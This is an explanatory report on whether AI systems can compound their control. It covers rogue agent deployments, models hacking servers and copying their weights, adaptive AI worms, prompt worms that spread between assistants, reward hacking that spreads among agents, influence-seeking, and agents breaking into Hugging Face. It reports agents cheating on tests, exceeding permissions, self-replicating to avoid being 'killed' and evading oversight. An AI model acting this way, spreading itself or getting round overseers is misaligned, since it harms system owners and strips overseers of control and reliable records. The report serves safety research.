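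METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It found that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or protected one from a determined effort to shut it down.

The agents' likely motive for acquiring extra computing power was to finish a task or appear to finish it, since agents facing hard tasks often cheated or exceeded their permissions. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. A deployment that exists only to finish a task has little reason to keep expanding once the task is done.

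To survive an investigation, an agent would need to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. 80,000 Hours explains that billing records, network logs and the agent's own transcripts would all have to be consistent with one another. In practice, the agents made obvious errors and gave incoherent justifications. METR's researcher inside Anthropic tested whether the company's best internal models could tell good plans for avoiding its oversight from bad ones, and they did little better than chance. He expected that a misbehaving agent that kept acting would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

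This protection could weaken quickly. If an agent must complete 100 independent steps and succeeds at each one 97% of the time, it completes the whole series in about 5% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it does so in 61%. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026, so its reassuring conclusion applies to the models of early 2026.

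The arrangement with the companies also limits how much outsiders can infer. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, including which deletions it challenged.

### What could keep the loop from growing

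Most ways of earning money have a limit. If a market for simple online work is worth $10,000 a day and instances divide it equally, it can support about 290 instances that each need $34 a day to break even. Beyond that, another instance would make them all run at a loss. An agent can move to another market, but its copies have the same skills and will tend to crowd into the same work.

A rogue agent would also compete with legitimate businesses that use similar AI. In the example, a business with the same $24 running cost can profit at $25 a day because nobody is deleting its instances, while a rogue agent needs $34 to cover running costs and replace deleted instances. If competition between businesses pushes income down towards $24, the rogue agent shrinks even if it is just as good at the work.

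Crimes such as fraud avoid this competition because honest rivals don't seek the same money, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under steady pressure to earn might gradually turn to crime. But fraud also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to find the agent, so a higher income might come with a higher removal rate.

Companies that provide payments and computing power can refuse to serve an agent. Many websites already require a phone number, an identity document or a test meant to be easy only for humans. Masumori and colleagues found that such barriers shut their agents out of much of the internet. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread across providers and countries, so central control would affect how common these agents are but would not rule them out.

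That may be right, but growth depends on how common they are. Identity checks can limit growth even if agents get past them, because getting past them costs money. If the checks raised the cost of setting up an instance from $100 to $300, the break-even income at 10% removal would rise from $34 to $54. An agent earning $44 could still start new instances, but R would fall from 2 to 0.67.

Cutting agents off from computing power altogether would be much harder. Suitable processors are spread around the world, sellers vary in how carefully they check their customers, and an agent with money could pay people to buy on its behalf. A network of small, separate groups might survive even a serious effort to remove it. But as a group adds processors, it has to make more purchases and use more electricity, which makes it easier to find.

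Legitimate developers also reinvest, and they start with far more money and computing power. If they grow faster than a rogue AI population, that population can grow every year and still become a smaller part of the whole. It would then have little chance of outbidding the rest of the industry or overtaking it in AI research, though it could still commit a great deal of fraud.

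## Can AI systems copy themselves faster than they are removed?

An agent that breaks into other people's computers does not have to pay for them, so its growth depends on how many working copies it makes before somebody finds and deletes them.

Copying also makes a failure harder to end. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem.

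Researchers have studied the copying of three different things, and the word "replication" gets used for all of them.

| What multiplies | What each new copy needs | What is left if the original stops |
|---|---|---|
| A model with its software | A computer with powerful processors | Complete copies that run by themselves |
| A malicious prompt | An AI system that reads it and passes it on | Text in files and in other systems' memories |
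| A habit of behaviour | An agent that sees the behaviour and imitates it | Records that other agents can still read |

The number of running AI systems grows only in the first case. In the other two, the systems were already running and something spreads between them, so an R above 1 may mean much less.

### Models that copy themselves to other machines

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran more than 1,000 trials for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent on one server had to break into another, copy the model's weights and software to it, and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy answered requests. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the agent knew where to find it.

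The main tests used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download. Some runs ended immediately because the model refused the task. Palisade left these runs out of its success rates, but the last column below counts them as failures.

| Test | Successes | Success rate | Rate with refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first copy | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first copy | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
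| Qwen3.5-122B, second copy in a chain | 10 of 114 | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third copy in a chain | 6 of 94 | 6% | 1% |

In the runs they did not refuse, the later copies gained full control of the target 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. In 111 of their 192 failures, they had control of the target but never started the helper agent meant to copy the model. Most of the other failures came later, while the helper was moving the model or getting it to run.

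In most of these trials, the researchers' software started each new round. When Qwen3.5-122B also had to launch its successor on the captured machine, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. This test is more relevant to whether copying can sustain itself, but two successes are too few to give a reliable rate.

Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B copy itself in a chain across rented machines in four countries. It started in Canada and reached the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different weakness each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the last copy could have continued when the researchers stopped it. The run shows that copies can make further copies without human help, but a single run is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

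### How many attempts a copy needs

If a copy makes n independent attempts before removal, and each succeeds with probability p, then R = np. The number of copies grows if each one makes more than 1/p attempts on average, which is about 3 at a success rate of 33% and about 17 at 6%.

Palisade found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. At one attempt an hour, even a copy that succeeds 6% of the time would make one new copy, on average, in about 17 hours. Palisade also cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that survived for ten days could make 240 attempts and produce about 14 new copies on average (R ≈ 14).

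An R of 14 is not a sensible forecast because it assumes 240 new targets that are as easy to attack as those in the laboratory. Each target also needs suitable processors. Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, ran on two high-end processors, and the smaller models used one. Few servers on the internet have such hardware, and Palisade thinks the likely bottleneck is finding ones that are also vulnerable.

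Suppose that only one in 100 of the machines a copy tries is suitable. The 33% success rate falls to 0.33%, so the copy needs about 300 attempts to make one new copy on average. At one attempt an hour, that takes twelve and a half days. If defenders remove the copy after ten days, R is 0.8 and the copies die out. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and a copy might rule out an unsuitable machine in seconds, which would raise R.

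Active defenders would lower R by blocking attempts and by deleting copies sooner. Refusals would lower it too, but they are weak protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs in the first round, none in the second and 78% in the third, so its refusals seem to have depended heavily on the details of the task. Anyone who released such a worm on purpose could keep trying until they found instructions the model accepted, and every copy would then carry those instructions.

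The attempts may not be independent either. If many machines share a weakness, success on one makes success on the next more likely, and a single security fix can make all the attempts fail.

### Why an 81% success rate did not close the loop

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, by far the best result in the study. It copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because outsiders cannot download Opus's own. Each copy therefore had Qwen's abilities, and its own success rate was more likely to be 19% than 81%.

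Here, Opus is like the company in Cadotte's example, whose authorised agents keep producing strays. At one attempt an hour, Opus would add about 19 copies of Qwen a day. If those copies averaged fewer than one successor each, their number would level off, and Anthropic could stop Opus from adding more by closing the account.

The 81% is more worrying as a sign of what downloadable models may soon be able to do. Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.5 in 16%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in about seven months. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B already matched GPT-5.4's success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

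In all of these runs, a person had told the agent to copy itself. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study in which Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". According to Palisade, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This evidence makes an accidental outbreak look less likely than a deliberate one. Once someone has released a worm, though, its spread doesn't depend on spontaneous attempts, because it carries instructions to copy itself.

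### A worm that plans its own attacks

Most computers cannot run a large AI model, but a worm could still use them to reach other machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that does this, built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. When it captures a machine with a suitable processor, it can install its own model there. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to that model. The worm works out an attack for each target, whereas Slammer and WannaCry each repeated a single attack.

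The researchers released the worm into an isolated test network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days, repeating the experiment 15 times. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent had seven generations. Only 44% of its attempts to take control worked, but different copies kept retrying the difficult targets until one succeeded.

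The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The Slammer worm spread across the internet in minutes. Guan and colleagues expect faster processors and more efficient models to shorten the five days, but for now people would have time to respond.

The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate rather than exponentially, by a little over three machines a day, then slowed as it approached the number of machines in the network and only the harder ones remained. The small network may also explain why the spread never accelerated, since the easiest targets would have been taken by the time there were many copies to attack the rest. A team that repaired four machines a day could have kept up, but it would have had to fix the weaknesses as well as delete the copies, because surviving copies could break into a cleaned machine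 again.

Guan and colleagues gave the worm nearly ideal conditions. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, let every machine reach every other, and used no antivirus software or monitoring. Nobody removed any copies, so the runs measured only the gain rate. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

Guan and colleagues also supplied the processors. In the main runs, all the copies shared a pool of them, so the worm never had to install its model. In a separate test, installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Five of the 33 machines represented ones with processors that could run the model. If a real company had only five such machines, defenders would have to find all five to stop the worm from planning further attacks, because copies switch to another processor when one fails.

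The experiment contains direct evidence of a loop. Copies of the worm shared the passwords they found, so breaking into one machine could give them access to another. The worm's ceiling is harder to state than that of WannaCry, which could not infect a computer with the right security fix. This worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts with the help of published descriptions. Its ceiling therefore depends on how quickly organisations fix new weaknesses as well as old ones.

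### Prompts that spread between assistants

A prompt injection is text in a file or message that an AI system mistakes for an instruction. A prompt injection that also causes the system to pass the text on is a prompt worm. As the worm spreads, more and more AI systems follow the same outsider's instructions, even though no model moves from one machine to another.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, simulated groups of people with personal AI assistants. The assistants had private memories and no contact with each other, but their owners exchanged files. The largest simulations began with 30 assistants and three files infected with a malicious prompt. The prompt reached 60–80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running two open-weight models. Assistants infected early on passed it to an average of 1.3 to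 2.1 others. This average, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out.

Other estimates are higher but depend on assumed contact rates. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying measured success rates of 40% to 84% by an assumed five contacts per cycle. With two contacts, the range would be 0.8 to 1.7, which includes values below and above the threshold of 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to warn that making a model ten times harder to infect does not lower R if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in that analysis passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

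The spread was also uneven, which averages don't show. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Checking the most widely shared files first would therefore protect many assistants with little effort. Resetting an assistant's memory is less useful, because the next infected file can infect it again.

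The main version of this attack relied on the attacker's server to restore the text whenever an assistant damaged it. Blocking that server would greatly weaken the worm, as registering one web address did with WannaCry. A version without a server, tested on a different model, infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs and reached a third assistant in a row in 12%.

Nearly every infected assistant sent the files it wrote to the server, so the attacker acquired a growing collection of other people's documents, while the assistants acquired nothing. The attacker's control can compound if those documents help the attacker reach more victims, but that is different from an AI system extending its own control.

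An attacker may also lose control of the message. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. In chains of up to ten agents, some ideas kept spreading after their original content had faded. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the technical system the agents were running on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

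Prompt worms have also appeared without anyone designing them by hand. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models, had found prompts that agents copied into their emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations and plans to train future models to resist these prompts.

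### Does imitation compound control or only harm?

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other without any malicious text. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code to get around it. When a shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record.

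Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads over several steps. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

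Some of that rise may not be imitation. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. An agent that continued in the same conversation often cheated again, but when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared.

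A related experiment helps explain why agents that rarely misbehave alone can do so in groups. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents unfinished work in which another model had already started doing something harmful. The agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Testing the agents alone would have missed most of this. But the researchers inserted the harmful work themselves, and they say they did not observe a chain reaction.

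Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell whether AI agents are copying each other or already share a tendency to behave the same way. In one of the 2026 incidents, many agents used a message board to exchange ways of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board attracted agents that were already trying to cheat as well as leading others to start, and the number of users overstates how much cheating spread by imitation.

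In Vaid's networks, the harm compounded for a few rounds, but control did not. A cheating agent gained, at most, acceptance of its work, and its imitators gave it no computers, money or access. The imitators resemble the companies in the earlier example that copied a purchasing agent's trick from a magazine. Freezing the first cheater's gains would not have slowed the others, but removing its work from the record might have, and Vaid suggests testing this.

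The answer could change if the habit involves gathering resources. Agents that learned from each other to steal passwords and put them in a common store would share a growing stock, much like the copies of the Toronto worm. Imitation can also make it harder for overseers to correct agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a Google DeepMind experiment found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automatic checker. The platform added each accepted proof to a library that the other agents consulted, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The overseers lost a reliable record of what the agents had achieved, although no agent gained power over them.

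Vaid's experiments show that cheating can propagate itself within a task, but offer little evidence that it continues beyond one. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a permanent memory or the training data of later models. A similar uncertainty affected EleutherAI's forecast, because its high-risk result depended on misbehaviour that propagates itself.

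### Replication in developers' safety policies

Leading developers now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Under Anthropic's original policy, the ability to self-replicate would trigger the company's third level of safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not automatically require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether the company can release it.

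Success rates in Palisade's tests rose steeply over the same period, which makes the timing awkward. Still, the old thresholds would not have covered part of the problem. The models that copied their own weights were Alibaba's, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not cover. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safety training.

A threshold based on a laboratory success rate would be hard to set. A 6% success rate could be enough for copies to multiply if vulnerable machines were plentiful and defenders slow, while copies with an 81% rate could die out if suitable machines were rare. To test for growth, a developer would have to measure how many working copies each copy makes on a realistic network while defenders try to remove them. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto team included defenders in its tests.

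## Does influence gained by an AI system bring it more influence?

Influence here means the ability to change what people, institutions or other AI systems do. An AI system can gain it without earning money or copying itself. A manager may follow its advice, a company may build its procedures around it, or other agents may take instructions from it, as when agents recruited other agents in July 2026. Influence counts as part of the controlled stock if the system can use it, and it compounds if having it brings the system more.

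When an AI system gains influence by being useful, the only visible result may be satisfied users. This can make it harder to detect than a break-in, which can set off an alarm, or rented servers, which appear on a bill.

### How trust widens permissions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle 100 tasks a month in one department. It gives the agent another department of the same size after every 100 tasks in which reviewers find no serious error. The agent earns its second department after a month. With two departments, it needs half a month to complete the next 100 tasks, and with three it needs a third of a month. If the reviewers never find a serious error, the agent works in ten departments after about 2.8 months. Each department it gains shortens the time it needs to earn the next one, so the arrangement passes the loop test.

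The growth also makes the agent's errors less likely to be caught. Suppose 1% of its tasks contain a serious error, and reviewers have time to check 50 tasks a month. With one department, they check half of the work, and the chance that they find no error in a batch of 100 tasks is about 60%. With ten departments, they check 5% of the work and that chance rises to about 95%, so the agent's record improves even though it makes errors at the same rate.

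The company can break this loop by extending the agent to at most one new department a month, however many tasks it completes. The agent then takes at least nine months to get from its first department to its tenth, which leaves time to hire more reviewers. The practitioners Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described the weaker checking and the gradual handover of authority, but nobody has measured whether the handover speeds itself up.

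### Systems that seek influence

The agent in this example does not need to want more departments, but *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers systems that do seek influence. In his account, developers train AI by testing a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeping those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well gets people to use the system and rely on it. Developers therefore cannot use the score alone to distinguish this policy from one that simply does what they want.

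Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many goals give a system reasons to seek influence (the instrumental convergence argument), and few possible goals match the one developers intend. Training changes policies gradually, however, so a system might learn roughly what its developers want before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But if it still understands the goal imperfectly when it reaches that point, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as better understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

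In this account, influence-seeking systems start by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Each success makes the next easier, so in this account influence brings more influence.

Correcting influence-seeking is the harder problem, because people who want to suppress it need to understand a system better than it understands them. If they give more influence to systems that seem harmless, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem harmless. Once AI systems can outthink their overseers, the overseers will need automated help, but those helpers will come from the same kind of training and may seek influence too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also warns that developers who train away the systems that visibly chase reward may be left with influence-seekers, which are harder to spot.

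People might also act too late. Christiano expects that countermeasures could be expensive and that society might not pay for them without a clear warning. But if people catch every small failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Eventually, society might depend so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seekers would then have less reason to keep behaving well, and a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. People could also lose control without bloodshed, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. In either case, people would be left with powerful systems that they probably could not remove, unlike after an ordinary accident.

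This argument is about what training could produce, and good behaviour today does little to confirm or refute it. For example, METR's May 2026 report contains no real cases. That is evidence against influence-seekers that grab power early, but only weak evidence against the kind Christiano describes, which would behave well at this stage.

### Losing influence when no system seeks it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did as it was told. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions need human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has taken around 60% for over a century. Governments also depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials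 who can refuse an order. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies that replace workers with AI use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers and grow wealthier still. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both for decades. Expectations can drive a similar cycle. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, and employers then have more reason to use AI.

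To show that the first of these loops is operating, an investigator would have to trace AI profits to a rule that would not otherwise have passed, and then trace further profits to that rule. Evidence of lobbying alone would not be enough, because every large industry lobbies. The investigator would also have to decide what counts as the system. The profits go to companies and their owners, so what any single AI system controls may not grow at all, and influence compounds only for the AI-run part of the economy as a whole.

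The correction test gives a clearer answer, because in this account almost every remedy has a drawback that discourages its use or creates a new weakness. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

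Rising living standards could hide a shift of influence from people to AI systems. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of all spending, and the spending they direct grows by 15% a year while the spending people direct grows by 3%. After about 42 years, AI systems would direct half of all spending, even though people would direct more than three times as much as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot meet their basic needs.

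The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every role, including those from which they could resist. Until then, the links between money, politics and culture can also work in people's favour, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these links can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. That is a good reason not to rely on them, but it does not establish which influence would be stronger.

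### AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies use their current models to develop the next ones. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, then AI capability contributes to its own growth.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers (figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving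 Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This measures AI helping its developers, not a failure. Anthropic holds the gains, and its staff decide what to train and can stop. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

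Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much AI speeds it up and how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose each step forward in capability multiplies the speed of research by s and the work needed for the next step by w. The steps come faster and faster if s is larger than w, and slow down if it is smaller. With s = 1.5 and w = 1.2, each step takes 80% as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, the fifth takes about two and a half. If the two numbers are swapped, the fifth step takes nearly 15 months, even though each step still makes research 20% faster.

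Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much help even a steady doubling requires. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

- **Ideas.** A model's capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. Doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute means finding better methods two to three times as fast.
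- **Labour.** Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times.
- **Harder problems.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that it is now worth about a tenfold speed-up.

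Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

That "if" is disputed, and a single change of pace cannot settle it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders cannot estimate s and w. Forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

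Faster research would become a loss of control if AI systems gained a say in how their successors behave that people could not detect or reverse. In a mild form, models have already inherited behaviour from an earlier system by accident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was emotionally volatile and called itself Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about it, and their texts entered the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could easily bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their models not to behave this way.

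No system planned Sydney's return, but a model that wrote training data, designed tests or chose between experiments would have far more opportunity to shape the next model. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

### Does the danger come once or with every generation?

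Some people who worry about highly influential AI think the danger comes only once. On this view, people lose if the first system to gain great influence is hostile, but they are probably safe for good if it is friendly, because almost any agent has reasons to keep its goals from changing. An AI that wants people to flourish would make sure it still wants this in a thousand years.

Others reply that the danger returns whenever an AI upgrades itself or designs a more advanced one. It can make mistakes about its successor's goals just as people can, though probably less obvious ones. A system that is friendly in nearly all situations might also lose its good goals permanently in a very unusual one, or have a tiny chance of choosing a disastrous plan on any given day. A first success would then prove little, since a flaw might take a long time to show.

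These views imply very different levels of risk. If the danger comes once and has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, people have a 90% chance of lasting safety. If the same risk returns with every generation, the chance of disaster within ten generations is about 65%. But if each generation halves the risk for the next, the total chance stays below about 19% however many generations follow. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI systems would get better at building safe successors, which nobody knows.

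A risk can add up over generations of AI systems without feeding its own growth. If each generation carries the same 10% risk, the total risk rises even if no generation influences the next. The failure compounds only if a flawed generation makes the next more likely to be flawed, for example by weakening the tests that its successor must pass.

### Would an AI build a successor it could not control?

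An AI may have a reason not to build a successor if it cannot be sure of the successor's goals. Gans (2018) makes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using an economic model in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI that makes paperclips could get more metal by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But the second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take the first one's resources too. The paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the second AI switched off. It would still switch on AIs that research better production methods, because these do not gather power and it can withhold resources from them.

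This result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve only by creating separate, specialised AIs. If it could gain power by itself and keep its original goals, it would face no rival. Gans leaves open which case is more realistic. He also considers a power-gathering AI whose goal is to hand over what it gains. Such an AI could never be certain it had finished, so it might go on gathering power with resources that the paperclip maker wanted.

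*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming specialised AIs. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips by bending wire, and it comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but to the first AI it is wasting metal that could have been bent. Even an exact copy could be a rival if the original's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself.

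Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making sure the successor has the right goals).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align successors |
| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improves without a pause |
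| Recognising the risk before the other two | Waits until it can both improve itself and align successors |
| Aligning before the other two | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely gain the ability to recognise the risk first and the ability to align last, because each ability seems to require most of what the easier one requires. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human level, at least if the AIs were the ones deciding.

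AIs that are reluctant to build successors may not be able to prevent them, because people build them too. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration implies that today's models are helping to build their replacements, so any such reluctance is not slowing the research loop today. This is consistent with Salib's argument, since he warned that people might push ahead and might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to do it. Salib also suggests that AIs could slow human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, which would prevent one loss of control by causing another.

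The brake could also fail if an AI expects its developers to retire it soon. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 50% of its goal without building a successor. A stronger successor would achieve 95% if it shared the goal and nothing if it did not, so building it is worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above 53%. But if the AI would achieve only 5% by waiting because it will soon be retired, a chance of just over 5% is enough. The routine replacement of old models could therefore give an AI a reason to risk building a successor that may not share its goal.

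Even a perfect barrier to building more capable successors would stop only one source of growth in an AI's influence. The AI could still gain wider permissions or make its owner rich enough to influence the law.

### Counting influence

Influence is harder to measure than money or copies, which an investigator can count directly, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system. If a manager follows an AI's recommendation in 90 of 100 decisions but would have made the same choice in 80 of those 90 anyway, the AI changed about 10 decisions.

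A company could estimate that difference by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of decisions. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the AI's influence was growing, unless the manager gradually learned to think like the AI. She would then agree with it in, say, 88 cases without seeing its advice, and the measured influence would fall to 2 decisions even though the real influence had grown.

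Influence can also overlap or go unused. If two AI advisers recommend the same thing and either could have persuaded the manager alone, removing one doesn't change the decision, even though together they determined it. A system that could persuade a government to change a law has that influence before it uses it, when there is nothing to observe yet.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators for whole societies. The economic ones include AI's share of economic output (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much these systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also track how much of the most popular cultural content comes from AI, and how complex new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

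These indicators measure how much influence AI has, but a loop exists only if existing influence speeds up further gains. A company could test this by widening an agent's permissions in randomly chosen departments, then comparing how much more authority those departments and the others handed over in the following months. An AI developer could train two small models that differ only in whether an older model selected their training data, then check which one behaves more like the older model.

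People's ability to correct the system may be the easiest part to measure. A company can tell its staff to work without the AI for a day, or to reverse one of the AI's decisions, and record how long the work takes. If the same exercise takes longer each time, people are losing the ability to correct the system, even if nobody can say how much influence it has.

People can also satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. Christiano gives the example of police who lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. Similarly, if a company required managers to overrule the AI in a tenth of cases, they might do so only where the choice did not matter.

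## Did the AI agent break-outs of 2026 stay bounded?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to test separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No more agents could take part than OpenAI had launched. Their access to other people's systems kept growing until defenders cut it off, and six days later other agents could still use some of what the attacking agents had gained.

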